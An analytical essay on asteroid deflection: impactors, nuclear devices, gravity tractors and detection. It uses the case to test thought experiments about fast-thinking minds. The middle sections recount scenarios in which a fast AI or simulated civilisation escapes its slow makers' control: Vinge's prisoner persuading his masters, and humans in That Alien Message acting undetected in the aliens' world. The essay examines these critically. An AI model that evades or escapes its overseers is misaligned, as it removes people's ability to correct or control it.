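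In a report for NASA, Ahrens and Harris estimated that a body 0.1 kilometres across would need an explosion of a few kilotons, a 1-kilometre body a few megatons, and a 10-kilometre body a few gigatons, years to decades before impact. An American B83 bomb releases 1.2 megatons and weighs 1.1 tons, according to Nesvold and colleagues. By these figures, two or three B83s might be enough for the 1-kilometre body, but the 10-kilometre body would take a few thousand. Nobody has tried a nuclear explosion on an asteroid, and treaties restrict nuclear weapons and explosions in space. A launch accident could also endanger people on the ground.

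Another option is to blow the asteroid to pieces on purpose. Ahrens and Harris thought this less efficient and less secure than deflection. *Deflection and Disruption of Asteroids on Collision Course with Earth*, which models an asteroid as a pile of hard spheres held together by gravity, found that scattering one completely takes about a hundred times the explosive energy of moving it intact. The danger is a bomb too strong to leave the asteroid intact but too weak to scatter it completely. When the warning is very short, though, blowing it up may be the only option left.

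The gentlest method is the *gravity tractor*, a spacecraft that hovers beside the asteroid and tows it by gravity alone. A mass *m* at a distance *d* from the asteroid's centre pulls it with an acceleration of *Gm*/*d*², where *G* is the gravitational constant. A 20-tonne spacecraft hovering 150 metres from the centre of the 140-metre asteroid would change the asteroid's speed by just under 2 millimetres a second each year. The earliest changes in speed have the most time to alter the asteroid's position, and after about eight and a half years it would have shifted by one Earth radius. The same spacecraft would need about 60 years to shift a kilometre-wide asteroid that far, even if it hovered as close in proportion to the asteroid's size.

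A gravity tractor works whatever the asteroid is made of, and it can steer precisely. If hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft left it on another dangerous path, for example, a tractor could correct its course. (Precise steering could also turn a harmless asteroid into a weapon.) But a tractor has to match speeds with the asteroid before it can begin, and an asteroid found a year ahead would reach Earth long before the tractor had deflected it enough.

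### Eighteen million attempts

Nesvold and colleagues compared the three methods across a wide range of orbits. They simulated six million objects between 50 metres and a kilometre across, placing each at the point of collision with Earth and running the solar system backwards for 15 years. This showed where each object would have been and when a telescope on Earth could first have spotted it. They assumed the telescope would miss objects that were too faint or within 60 degrees of the Sun.

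A single rocket, roughly as powerful as the Delta IV Heavy, then launched as soon as the object was discovered. The simulation calculated how much the rocket could carry to the object, how large a delta-v each method would give, and whether the object still hit Earth. It tried three methods on each of six million objects, for a total of 18 million attempts. The researchers used the results to train a machine-learning program, which could predict the outcome for other groups of objects with about 93 per cent accuracy.

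When the program used a more realistic population of near-Earth asteroids, none of the three methods worked for 49 per cent of them. Nuclear explosives succeeded against 49 per cent, impactors against 47 per cent and gravity tractors against 33 per cent. Nuclear explosives are far more powerful than impactors but succeeded only slightly more often. In most of the failures, extra force would not have helped much because the rocket arrived too late or never arrived. The size of an object's orbit was the best predictor of success, most likely because it affects how early a telescope can see the object.

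Under the study's own formula for sizes, about five in six of the asteroids are less than 140 metres across, big enough to devastate a city or a region but not the world, so the result does not mean that civilisation has an even chance of ending. Small asteroids are also fainter, so telescopes find them later.

Some of the assumptions are generous to the defenders. The rocket is always ready, the first sighting is enough to establish the orbit, and deliberation takes no time, so thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't let them launch any sooner. Other assumptions make their task harder. They get one rocket and one attempt, have nothing waiting in space, and can't discover an asteroid more than 15 years before impact.

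DART has also cast doubt on one of the more pessimistic results. Nesvold and colleagues assumed that small "rubble piles", loose heaps of rock held together by gravity, have a β close to zero, meaning that they hardly respond to an impact. On that assumption, impactors worked against only 18 per cent of them. But Dimorphos appears to be a rubble pile, and its β was about 2. One asteroid can't show how all rubble piles behave, but it is no longer safe to assume that they hardly respond to impacts.

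The comets in the study remain a worry. Against small comets on orbits that reach towards Jupiter, nuclear explosives worked 56 per cent of the time, impactors 39 per cent and tractors only 5 per cent.

### Finding them in time

By early December 2026, astronomers had catalogued 43,227 near-Earth asteroids, according to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre. Its risk list, which includes every object with a calculated chance of hitting Earth, however small, held 2,221.

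The catalogue is far more complete for large asteroids because they reflect more sunlight. Surveys had found more than 90 per cent of kilometre-wide near-Earth asteroids over a decade ago, and astronomers almost certainly know of any that are 10 kilometres across. The main gap is in the middle sizes. Darth Sahara (2026), in the Russian news report *Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный астероид*, reports that only 30 per cent of asteroids between 100 and 300 metres across have been catalogued.

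The outlook for the largest objects is reassuring, except for comets. A comet falling in from the outer Solar System can be 10 kilometres across and still go unseen until its final approach, because it has spent the preceding centuries too far away for any telescope to detect.

Small asteroids arrive unseen because they are faint except when very close, and some come from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can't look for them. The object that exploded over the Russian region of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was faint and came from the Sun's direction. It was only about 17 metres across, but Nesvold and colleagues note that it injured more than a thousand people.

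A few nights of observations of a new asteroid fit many slightly different orbits. Projected years ahead, these orbits spread out into a long strip of possible positions. Suppose the strip is 1.27 million kilometres long, every part of it is equally likely, and Earth lies within it. Earth covers a hundredth of the strip, so the chance of impact is 1 per cent. If better observations shrink the strip to a third of its length and Earth is still in it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero. Astronomers should therefore expect the probability to rise for a while, even for an asteroid that is going to miss.

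Asteroid 2024 YR4 followed this pattern. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal asteroid warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The chance of it hitting Earth in December 2032 rose above 3 per cent before that danger passed, and the chance of it hitting the Moon then reached 4.3 per cent (Parolari, 2026, *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*). James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 ruled out both impacts for at least a century (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*). The asteroid is about 61 metres across.

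The rule of thumb suggests that 2024 YR4 would have been easy to deflect. With seven years left and the density used in the table, it would have needed about a third of a DART-sized impact. But for the first weeks nobody could tell whether it needed deflecting, and it took a further year to rule out a collision with the Moon. Governments facing a real threat would have to decide whether to start building a spacecraft when the chance of impact was 1 per cent, and probably waste their money, or wait for certainty and lose time they might need to deflect the asteroid.

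Radar can shorten the wait. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports that radar echoes in March 2021 helped rule out the last possible impacts by Apophis, an asteroid that will pass Earth in 2029. Combined with ordinary observations, they cut the uncertainty in its position at that pass from hundreds of kilometres to a few. But few stations can send radar signals. The dish at Arecibo in Puerto Rico stopped operating in 2020, and in November 2026 the largest dish at Goldstone in California was out of use for maintenance.

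New telescopes should fill some of the gap in the catalogue. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile has begun a long survey that is likely to find millions of asteroids, some of them near Earth, according to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*. NASA is also building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat instead of their reflected light, which makes dark ones easier to find. Its sunshade will let it search closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. The sunshade was nearly in its final form in October 2026 (NASA, 2026), but the telescope had not yet launched. Meanwhile, ESA's centre counted a few hundred fewer discoveries in 2026 than at the same point in 2025.

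### Knowledge, preparation and means

A defence against an asteroid can fail because people don't know enough, because they haven't built the equipment they need, or because no equipment they could have in time would be enough. Which of these matters most depends on the asteroid's size.

If a 140-metre asteroid were ten years from impact, the most likely obstacle to deflecting it would be a lack of information. One large impactor could deliver several times the push needed, but an asteroid of this size is more likely than not to be missing from the catalogue. If it is catalogued, its mass and structure will probably be uncertain, as they were for Dimorphos. A scout spacecraft could measure them, but that would take a few years. Sending two or three impactors instead of one might deal with the same uncertainty in less time.

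For a kilometre-wide asteroid, the main thing missing is preparation. Astronomers have probably found it already, and bombs of the right power exist, but nobody has a tested way to use one or a suitable spacecraft and rocket ready. Ten years may be enough time to prepare. With only one year left, we would also lack the means, because the spacecraft could not be ready in time.

For the 10-kilometre asteroid, however, knowing its exact mass and structure would help in aiming the push but would not greatly reduce the force needed, even with ten years left. Deflecting it would still take about a million DART spacecraft or a few gigatons of nuclear yield. At 1.1 tons per bomb, that yield would require launching roughly 3,000 tons of warheads into deep space, plus the spacecraft to carry them, and getting them to the asteroid years before impact. The laws of physics allow a civilisation to have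 such a fleet, but ours does not have one. If the object were a comet discovered a year before impact, we would need ten times the push and would have to use whatever was already ready to launch.

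## Thought experiments about fast and slow minds

Thinking faster would not add rockets to the launch pad, though it might lead to a better use of the ones already there. Writers who expect a great deal from fast thinking have mostly made their case with stories. The best known are about prisoners, aliens, a dropped teacup and some teenagers, not asteroids, and they make speed feel like an enormous advantage. One way to test that feeling is to change one detail of a story at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds.

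### A prisoner with slow jailers

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a short early version of this thought experiment in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He imagines a person confined to a house with limited access to outside data. The masters who control that access think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to get free after some years of thinking. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters.

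Speed is so useful here because the masters can open the door, and the prisoner only has to work out what to tell them. Suppose instead that the only way out is a tunnel that takes five years to dig. The prisoner's muscles are no faster than anyone else's, so the digging still takes five years, which the prisoner experiences as five million.

Vinge didn't think speed was all that mattered. He calls fast human-level thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after living through a thousand years. He also guesses that a mind like the prisoner's would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks is about 57,000 years to the prisoner, so burnout hardly matters if he needs only five years, though it matters more in a story that takes longer.

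### Half a billion years in three days

In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), the prisoner is the whole human race. The average IQ is 140 by our standards, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, the stars begin to change. Each second, one star becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, which conveys one bit of information. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when they have conveyed a little over four million bits, roughly as much data as a half-megabyte photograph.

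Physicists and code-breakers have ten years to study the pattern before the stars start again. They work out that it is probably a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the second picture shows that some of the objects move. More pictures follow every ten years. By the fifth, the scientists understand the physics well enough to know almost exactly what they will see.

The pictures are frames of a video, and the humans are living in a computer simulation run by the aliens who are sending it. After thousands of years, the humans realise that the aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". A million years go by before the aliens explain how to reply. The humans eventually gain the power to act freely in the aliens' world without the aliens suspecting anything. By then, half a billion years have passed for the humans, but only three days have passed for the aliens since they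 began speaking.

If an alien day is as long as ours, the humans are living about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. The ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens, and nearly two thousand years of human history pass in one of their seconds.

The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the slow, trusting aliens stand for us. Readers are led to conclude that a mind much faster and cleverer than its makers could escape their control before they noticed anything wrong, even if they had told it very little. Yudkowsky's stated moral is about evidence, and it is that even Einstein came nowhere near to making full use of what he observed. (He adds that a superintelligence would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.)

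It is hard to say how much of the humans' victory comes from speed, because they have many other advantages. Almost all the brainpower on Earth goes into studying the message, and a hundred million more people are later born into the crew that keeps watch. The humans are cleverer than we are and much cleverer than the aliens, whose Einsteins they rate at about the level of their own undergraduates. One commenter complained that the story shows only that we shouldn't simulate billions of brilliant people at enormous speed, give them a vast universe to develop in, and then ignore them. Another replied that avoiding this mistake wouldn't make every other kind of AI safe. Both points are fair, but the second relies on reasons from outside the story.

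The humans might still win without their high IQs, only later. Yudkowsky thinks our own civilisation would probably manage the physics too, given ten years for each frame. Success looks much less likely if there are far fewer people. Another commenter argued that if Einstein were alone in a fast computer and saw one picture every ten years, he would go mad and die. The story's scientists stay sane and productive because they have colleagues, students and a world to observe.

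That world, including its telescopes, schools and laboratories, also runs as fast as they do, and only the aliens' side of the conversation is slow. A fast-thinking civilisation facing an asteroid, by contrast, has to wait for its own telescopes and factories as well as for the asteroid. In Yudkowsky's story, any powerful AI or nanotechnological device that the humans try to build melts down, but they have everything else that a technological civilisation normally has.

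Of the humans' advantages in the story, patience is the hardest to believe in. They pursue one project for half a billion years, about a hundred thousand times as long as people have kept written records. Yudkowsky puts most of the population into frozen sleep while nine geniuses at a time run the planet. The geniuses are clones already known to work well together, and computer safeguards supervise them. This explains how the humans might wait that long, but not why the arrangement would never break down. A mind that burned out after 57,000 years, as the one Vinge describes might, would last about thirty seconds of the aliens' three days.

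Even these humans spend most of the story waiting for physical events. Talking to the aliens and learning how their world works takes about 35 minutes by the aliens' clock. The other 99 per cent of the three days seems to go mostly on work in the aliens' world, which happens at the aliens' pace. The humans can "begin to do things at a reasonable speed" only when that work is finished.

The delay does not harm the humans because no date has been set for their destruction. If the aliens had planned from the start to switch the simulation off after two days, the humans would have had more than 300 million years to think, but the plan in the story would still have come too late. Like the people threatened by the asteroid, they would have needed a plan that required less waiting.

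### A dropped teacup

Bostrom's thought experiment about a falling teacup involves one fast mind and no enemy. In the passage that Milan quotes, a friend drops the cup, and a mind running at ten thousand times human speed has several hours before it lands, enough to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. The cup descends "like a comet silently gliding through space" toward a planet.

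Several hours is a generous estimate. A cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which is an hour and a quarter of subjective time at that speed. It would have to fall from nearly six metres to take three subjective hours.

The passage persuades readers that the mind has plenty of time, which is true for reading or sleeping. Catching the cup, which is not on Bostrom's list, differs because something would have to move. If the mind controls a robot hand two metres from where the cup will land, the hand must cover two metres while the cup falls one. It therefore has to accelerate at twice the rate of gravity, and harder still if it must slow down before touching the cup. Whether that is possible depends on the robot's motors.

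Faster thinking would help a little. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, which is nearly half the time the cup takes to fall. A mind ten times faster than ours would cut nine-tenths of that delay, leaving the hand more time to move. A mind ten thousand times faster than ours would save only another fiftieth of a second.

Ordering the new cup is quick too, but if the shop promises next-day delivery, the mind will wait 27 subjective years for the cup to arrive.

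Sandberg explains that the world is sluggish to a fast controller because the parts that move things respond slowly, and in many physical systems the delay grows in proportion to the system's size. Fast computing therefore helps small systems most. *Superintelligence 5* mentions Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind might partly cope with the slow outside world by being very tiny or virtual. Either might suit a mind that works with small objects or data, but wouldn't make it easier to move a billion tonnes of rock.

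### People in slow motion

Critch uses a similar contrast to make humans look slow. In 2022, after about twelve years of telling people that AI might wipe out humanity, he wrote that people would ask for one story of how it could happen, think of a way to prevent that scenario, and feel safe again until they heard another. He found it worked better to begin with speed. Transistors can switch about ten million times faster than brain cells can fire, so digital minds might eventually think ten million times faster than we do.

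Critch then shows a slow-motion video of people at a station and asks the listener to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act at the higher speed. That year would contain ten million subjective years for the systems, and we would seem nearly motionless to them, like plants or rocks. He wants the listener to see that people could come to harm in many ways in such a world, even without specifying which.

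Critch's video shows only a small part of the speed difference he describes. He put the slowdown at around a hundred times, but a commenter calculated from the filming speed that it was probably closer to 26 times. At ten million times, one second would last almost four months. The people in the video are also mostly standing around, so they wouldn't move much at any speed. Another commenter preferred a similar video in which a girl runs past, because Critch's could be mistaken for a still photograph.

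Critch reported trying the argument on around 30 people, about half of them with the video. He said everyone seemed more thoughtful once he had compared humans to plants, and those who watched the video seemed to spend considerably longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. This is weak evidence about persuasion, since Critch was judging his own conversations and didn't say how he decided who would see the video. It is no evidence about whether people's ideas were correct.

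One commenter asked whether the video made people's view of the danger more accurate or only made them more worried. Critch answered that for someone who starts out seeing no risk, it improves accuracy more than most arguments of that length. He may be right about such people, but someone who already takes the risk seriously could easily come away overestimating how much speed matters.

The main problem is that Critch speeds up actions as well as decisions. Several commenters objected that the physical world would not keep up. A faster steering computer doesn't make a drone turn any faster. One commenter pointed out that the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so making a drone's movements a hundred times faster would take at least ten thousand times the energy. At Critch's full speedup, an arm that normally moves at one metre a second would have to move at 10,000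 kilometres a second, about a thirtieth of the speed of light.

If a fast mind can't also act fast, the argument is weaker but still worrying. Decisions matter a lot against people, and commenters noted that a fast AI could hold thousands of conversations at once while giving each person its full attention. Others answered that it would still have to wait for people to reply and act. One participant found this "more worrying than reassuring", because any AI that could manage without people would then have an advantage over those that couldn't.

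The same participant compared a hundredfold speed difference to a war in which one side gets only four days a year. That overstates the handicap, because it takes away the slow side's days for acting as well as thinking. An army whose generals could think on only four days a year would be in serious trouble, but its walls would still stand and its factories would still run on the other 361 days.

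The figure of ten million is open to doubt as well. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors with neurons to show how fast human-style thinking could be in principle, not to predict how many transistor operations it would take to simulate a neuron in full. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* allows up to about a thousand clock cycles for each thought and arrives at a speed-up of one million. A commenter on Critch's argument thought a speed-up of a hundred was much more plausible than ten million, and that the argument mostly worked at the lower speed too. That seems right if the slow side is human, since the fast side would still have a hundred years to plan for each of ours.

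### Teenagers with a 20,000-year head start

Deutsch told Harris in conversation that worrying about AI getting away from us was like worrying about wayward teenagers, whose ideas differ from their parents'. Harris asked him to imagine teenagers of ordinary intelligence who think a million times faster than their parents. If the parents left them alone for a week, they would have the equivalent of 20,000 years to scheme. Their goals could move a long way from ours before anyone noticed.

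Deutsch replied that nobody does 20,000 years of thinking in one jump. The teenagers would first have done 10,000 years, before that 5,000, and at some point only one. He assumed that they began in our culture and shared our values, so at that point they would want to take us along with them. If they were only five years ahead, we could adopt their ideas where theirs were better and persuade them where ours were. He added that faster hardware would be available to people too, eventually as brain implants, so parents would not have to stay slow.

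Harris objected that all this could happen in minutes or hours, and he is right if the teenagers think at a million times human speed. They would finish their first year of thinking in 32 seconds, and would be five years ahead in under three minutes and 5,000 years ahead in less than two days. Each step may be small for the teenagers, but their parents have no time to follow it. During a ten-minute talk with a parent about the first year's ideas, the teenagers would go through another 19 years of thinking.

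The teenagers could wait for their parents. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, and minds that run on a computer might be able to pause themselves between questions. Deutsch's small steps would then work at any speed. But this protection would depend on the teenagers' willingness to stop, or on somebody's power to stop them, and Harris worries about what happens without either. If the teenagers never paused and their parents wanted a week to absorb each year of new ideas, the parents could keep up only if the teenagers thought no more than about 52 times faster than they did.

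Deutsch also replied that before anyone can build minds that race ahead in minutes, people will have technology that does the same over years, and they will be able to use it on themselves. This is a better reply than the one about small steps, because it gives people calendar time to adapt. If AI that thinks twice as fast as we do came first, followed by AI that thinks ten times and then fifty times as fast, and each stage lasted some years, people might learn a good deal about living with fast minds before they met a very fast one.

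But people wouldn't necessarily get faster at the same rate. A faster chip can speed up a program as soon as someone installs it, but to speed up a brain, we would need to know how to connect the chip to it. Harris suggested that fast AI might be easier to build than brain implants, and that we might even need the AI to tell us how the implants should work. Deutsch found this rather implausible but accepted it for the sake of argument.

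He then compared the fast minds to our descendants 20,000 years from now. Their values would probably seem alien to us, he said, and we might wrongly think them horrible, just as people from 20,000 years ago might be wrongly horrified by us. Harris answered that we would not be around to meet those descendants, but we would have to live alongside the AI, and its aims might leave no room for us.

Deutsch's comparison is also in tension with his earlier claim that only a difference in hardware could make the teenagers diverge. Our descendants might have brains like ours and still develop alien values, because they would have had thousands of years of experience that we had not shared. Speed could separate two groups in the same way. Deutsch is right that speed alone need not make minds hostile. But when the steps take seconds, his reply doesn't explain how the slow side could keep up unless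 the fast side chooses to wait.

### Opponents and rocks

The table sets the stories beside the asteroid case from the beginning.

| Case | Who is fast | What stays slow | What the fast side has | Its obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's prisoner | One mind, a million times | The masters and the prisoner's body | Limited data and a way to talk | The masters |
| *That Alien Message* | Humanity and its whole world, about 60 billion times | The aliens and their world | A whole civilisation and endless patience | Aliens who suspect nothing |
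| Bostrom's teacup | One mind, 10,000 times | The friend, the cup and the delivery | A way to order things | None, since the cup can break |
| Critch's video | AI all over the world, up to 10 million times | People, and in practice machinery | Control of a great deal of technology | People |
| Harris's teenagers | AI of human intelligence, a million times | The parents | Time alone to think | The parents |
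| Asteroid in ten years | Everyone on Earth, 1,000 times | Factories, rockets and the asteroid | The planet's industry | A rock on a fixed path |

Every story except the teacup one sets the fast side against slower minds, whose slowness it can exploit. The slower minds may notice too late or respond to a situation that has already changed, and this gets worse the faster their opponent thinks. An asteroid doesn't react to its opponent at all, so it has no slow reactions to exploit.

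Slow minds can also be useful to a fast one. Vinge's prisoner escapes with the masters' help, and the humans in Yudkowsky's story act in the aliens' world through things the aliens have already built. People trying to stop an asteroid have no such help and can use only their own factories.

None of the five stories requires the fast side to stop a physical event by a fixed date. The teacup story comes closest, because the cup is an inert object on a predictable path with a known time of impact, and Bostrom compares it to a comet. But the fast mind lets the cup break and orders another, whereas the inhabitants of a planet can't replace their planet.

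In a scenario closer to the asteroid problem, the novelist Greg Egan imagines meteors of unprecedented speed threatening an alien world. Its inhabitants launch a ship on which generations can live and work while only a few years pass at home, and they plan to develop their defence on board. The extra time comes from the physics of the voyage rather than from faster brains, so it is available for work in the ship's workshops as well as for thinking.

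## What gets faster when thinking gets faster

Unlike the travellers on Egan's ship, a fast-thinking civilisation gains extra time only for thinking, so how much sooner it finishes a job depends on how much of the job is thought:

total time = thinking time / *k* + acting time

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a shopping trip to show how speeding up one part of a task affects the total time. The trip takes three hours, with two spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one spent choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but choosing groceries still takes an hour. The whole trip now takes 72 minutes, compared with 18 if everything were ten times faster. Even instant travel would save only another twelve minutes.

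Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl on what a computer gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to work that people share with AI, gives the usual formula. If *N* processors can share a fraction *p* of a job, they finish the whole job 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*) times as fast as one processor would. However many processors there are, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). For fast minds, *p* is the share of the job that consists of thinking, and *k* takes the place of *N*. A job that is half thinking can go at most twice as fast, and one that is nine-tenths thinking can go at most ten times as fast.

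*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of budget for medical research. Its example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory, three of them spent waiting for biological processes that nobody can speed up. If AI does the mental work a hundred times faster, the project still takes about a year. It drops to 3.6 months only if robots also do the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster. The three-month wait then rises from 8 to 83 per cent of the project's total time. These speed-ups come from the high end of published results, often for single tasks, and seven of the eight senior researchers consulted thought the speed-up for running experiments was too optimistic.

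### Twelve years' warning

Suppose a kilometre-wide asteroid will hit Earth in 12 years. Ordinary humans would need five years to decide what to do and design a mission, two years to build it and three years to fly it, so they would reach the asteroid with two years left. The table shows the results for higher thinking speeds, using the rule of thumb that the change needed in the asteroid's speed is 7 centimetres a second divided by the number of years left.

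| Speed-up factor | Time to decide and design | Years left at the push | Change in speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 2 | 3.5 cm/s |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 4.5 | 1.6 cm/s |
| 10 | 6 months | 6.5 | 1.1 cm/s |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 7 | 1 cm/s |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 7 | 1 cm/s |

At *k* = 1,000 the push can be 3.5 times smaller. That would take about 50 of the ten-tonne impactors imagined earlier instead of 175, which could easily determine whether the planet can manage the programme. For other sizes of asteroid the gain matters less. One impactor could deflect a 140-metre asteroid with either two or seven years left, and a 10-kilometre asteroid would take about 50,000 even with seven.

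Most of the benefit comes from the first modest increase in speed, since thinking ten times faster saves four and a half of the five years. Whether fast minds think a thousand or a million times faster than we do hardly matters here, though it matters a great deal in some stories about them.

The table counts all five years of design as thinking, which favours the fast civilisation. Design usually also involves testing parts and measuring the asteroid, and how much of that a clever enough mind could skip is a separate question. If one of the five years went on engine tests that nobody could shorten, the fast civilisation would push the asteroid with six years left instead of seven.

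But the fast civilisation can keep thinking after construction starts. It has 5,000 subjective years during construction and flight to check its calculations and rewrite the spacecraft's software, although it can't change the hardware after launch.

### One year's warning

With one year's warning, the same plan fails at any thinking speed, because building and flying alone take five years. *k* can matter only if the acting time is shorter than the lead time.

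A 2021 exercise gave planners six months' warning of an imaginary asteroid impact. In *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario*, Barbee, Benson and colleagues (2021) told the participants that in real life nobody could have launched a spacecraft in time. The team then worked out what might be possible if rockets had been ready to go, with launch no sooner than 12 days after discovery.

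Even then, no spacecraft could have reached the asteroid more than about three months before impact. By then the asteroid would have needed a push of 65.9 centimetres a second, up from 25.5 on the day of discovery. If it was around 130 metres across, that meant hitting it with 294 tonnes of spacecraft, or about 37 launches of a planned heavy version of NASA's SLS rocket. This calculation assumes no extra push from debris. Estimates of β, the factor by which debris multiplied the push from DART, range from about 2 to 5, and a commonly quoted value of 3.6 would cut the number to about ten launches. Such a hard push would almost certainly have broken the asteroid up by accident. The planners concluded that blowing it apart with a nuclear explosive would have been the only practical option in space, if they had had a rocket to carry the explosive.

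Apart from the 12 days before launch, there was almost no thinking time in this schedule for a faster mind to remove.

### The price of moving things faster

Speeding up the factories to match the people designing for them would require energy that rises with the square of the speed, as one of Critch's commenters pointed out about drones, and power that rises even faster.

A crane carries a ten-tonne load 20 metres in 40 seconds, speeding up for the first half of the journey and slowing down for the second. It reaches a top speed of one metre a second and gives the load 5,000 joules of kinetic energy, which takes an average of 250 watts during the acceleration. Doing the job ten times faster takes a hundred times the energy in a tenth of the time, and so a thousand times the power. That is 250 kilowatts, which is still reasonable for a motor.

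To keep up with minds at *k* = 1,000, though, the crane would have to move its load in a twenty-fifth of a second. It would need 250 gigawatts, about half the average electricity output of the United States, and the load would have to survive an acceleration about 5,000 times that of gravity. Factories can probably run several times faster than they do today, but not a thousand times faster.

Shortening the flight also takes a lot of fuel. A rocket has to carry the fuel it will burn later, so its starting mass grows exponentially with the speed it must gain. With hydrogen and oxygen, among the best chemical fuels, each extra 3 kilometres a second roughly doubles the starting mass, or halves the payload if the rocket's size is fixed.

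Suppose an extra 3 kilometres a second would halve the three-year flight in the twelve-year example. The spacecraft would arrive with eight and a half years left instead of seven, which reduces the push needed by less than a fifth. That isn't worth losing half the payload, even though a faster impactor hits harder. With only one year's warning, the loss may be worth accepting, because a slower spacecraft wouldn't arrive in time.

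### Ways to need less acting time

Besides pushing the same machinery harder, a civilisation can use its intelligence to look for a design that takes less time to build or fly, organise work so that more of it happens at once, or do much of the work before anyone has spotted an asteroid.

The Human Genome Project shows that better methods can cut the time physical work takes. If Anyone Builds It points out that people expected the project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Improved methods and equipment did most of the mapping in the last two years. The supplement argues that fast, brilliant minds would notice what was slowing them down and work on it. They surely would, but the genome project still took 13 years, and people had to develop and build the improved equipment before it could speed up the work.

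An asteroid mission might save time by adapting a nearly finished satellite or by using a rocket's upper stage as the impactor. But a hastily adapted spacecraft is more likely to fail, and after a three-year flight there may be no time for another attempt. Even a fairly simple mission takes years to do properly. According to Scientific American's *NASA Asteroid Threat Practice Drill Shows We're Not Ready*, DART took more than five years from concept to impact, and deflecting the imaginary asteroid in the drill would have required at least 12 spacecraft like it.

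Building twelve spacecraft need not take twelve times as long as building one, because separate teams can work at the same time. The gains from parallel work can be large. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry laboratory that handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than people working by hand. But parallel work doesn't shorten steps that have to happen one after another, and a dozen spacecraft flying together still take three years to arrive.

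The economist Phil Trammell writes that a robot factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). Somebody has to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell expects better tools, such as accurate simulators, to let more of this work happen at once, but inventing those tools is also research and takes time.

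Larger teams also need more coordination. Ten people make 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred people make 4,950. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, an observation from software projects that this overhead can cancel the benefit of adding people to a late project. A fast-thinking civilisation would get through its meetings sooner, because they are mostly thinking and talking. It would still have to pay for a dozen production lines, and it might have to scrap some of the work if it started building before it had settled the design.

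Preparation can save more time than either of these because it removes work from the schedule. Nuth (2025), in *Rapid Response to an Impact Threat*, proposes keeping spacecraft designs up to date, but notes that several years would still pass between approval and the first launch. If the spacecraft were already built, tested and in storage, they could launch within three to six months of approval, depending on when the asteroid could be reached.

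In the twelve-year example, suppose ordinary humans already have such spacecraft in storage. They argue for a year, take six months to launch and fly for three years, so they reach the asteroid with seven and a half years left. They arrive six months earlier than those who think a thousand times faster but had prepared nothing, because having the spacecraft ready saves more time here than faster thinking does.

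The drawback of building spacecraft in advance is that people have to pay for them before knowing whether they will be needed. Their parts go out of date, and they may not suit the asteroid that turns up. The Washington Times (2026) reports that no DART-class spacecraft is ready. Finding asteroids earlier is another kind of preparation, and Barbee and colleagues recommended making it the next priority because the technology was affordable and already under development. NASA has budgeted $1.2 billion to develop the NEO Surveyor telescope, which is due to launch by June 2028.

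Preparation also makes fast thinking more valuable. When construction takes years, a month of argument about whether to launch adds little to the delay. If a spacecraft could leave within weeks, the same argument might be most of the delay, and at *k* = 1,000 it would take 43 minutes.

### What faster computing is worth

Sandberg writes that one reason to want a calculation sooner is that some answers are useful only if they arrive in time. A weather forecast that takes years to compute, for example, is worthless. He quotes Bostrom's rule that a discovery is worth only as much as having the answer earlier than it would otherwise have come. By that rule, a fast computer that finds an asteroid's orbit one day before an ordinary computer would have is worth one day of lead time.

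If computers keep improving, a long calculation may finish sooner if you wait and run it on a newer machine. Suppose a calculation would take five years on today's computers, and computing speed doubles every 18 months. Somebody who waits 1.8 years and then buys a computer more than twice as fast would finish in four years from now, including the wait. A civilisation might likewise delay its asteroid plans until it has faster minds or better tools, but this works only if the improvement is predictable, and each year of waiting increases the push needed to deflect the asteroid.

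Faster thinking also helps with steering. Sandberg explains that a controller that reacts too slowly swings from side to side, like a novice steering a boat, and that the swinging can stop abruptly once the controller reacts fast enough. An impactor closing at 6 kilometres a second travels 360 kilometres between corrections if it adjusts its aim once a minute, and 6 kilometres if it does so once a second.

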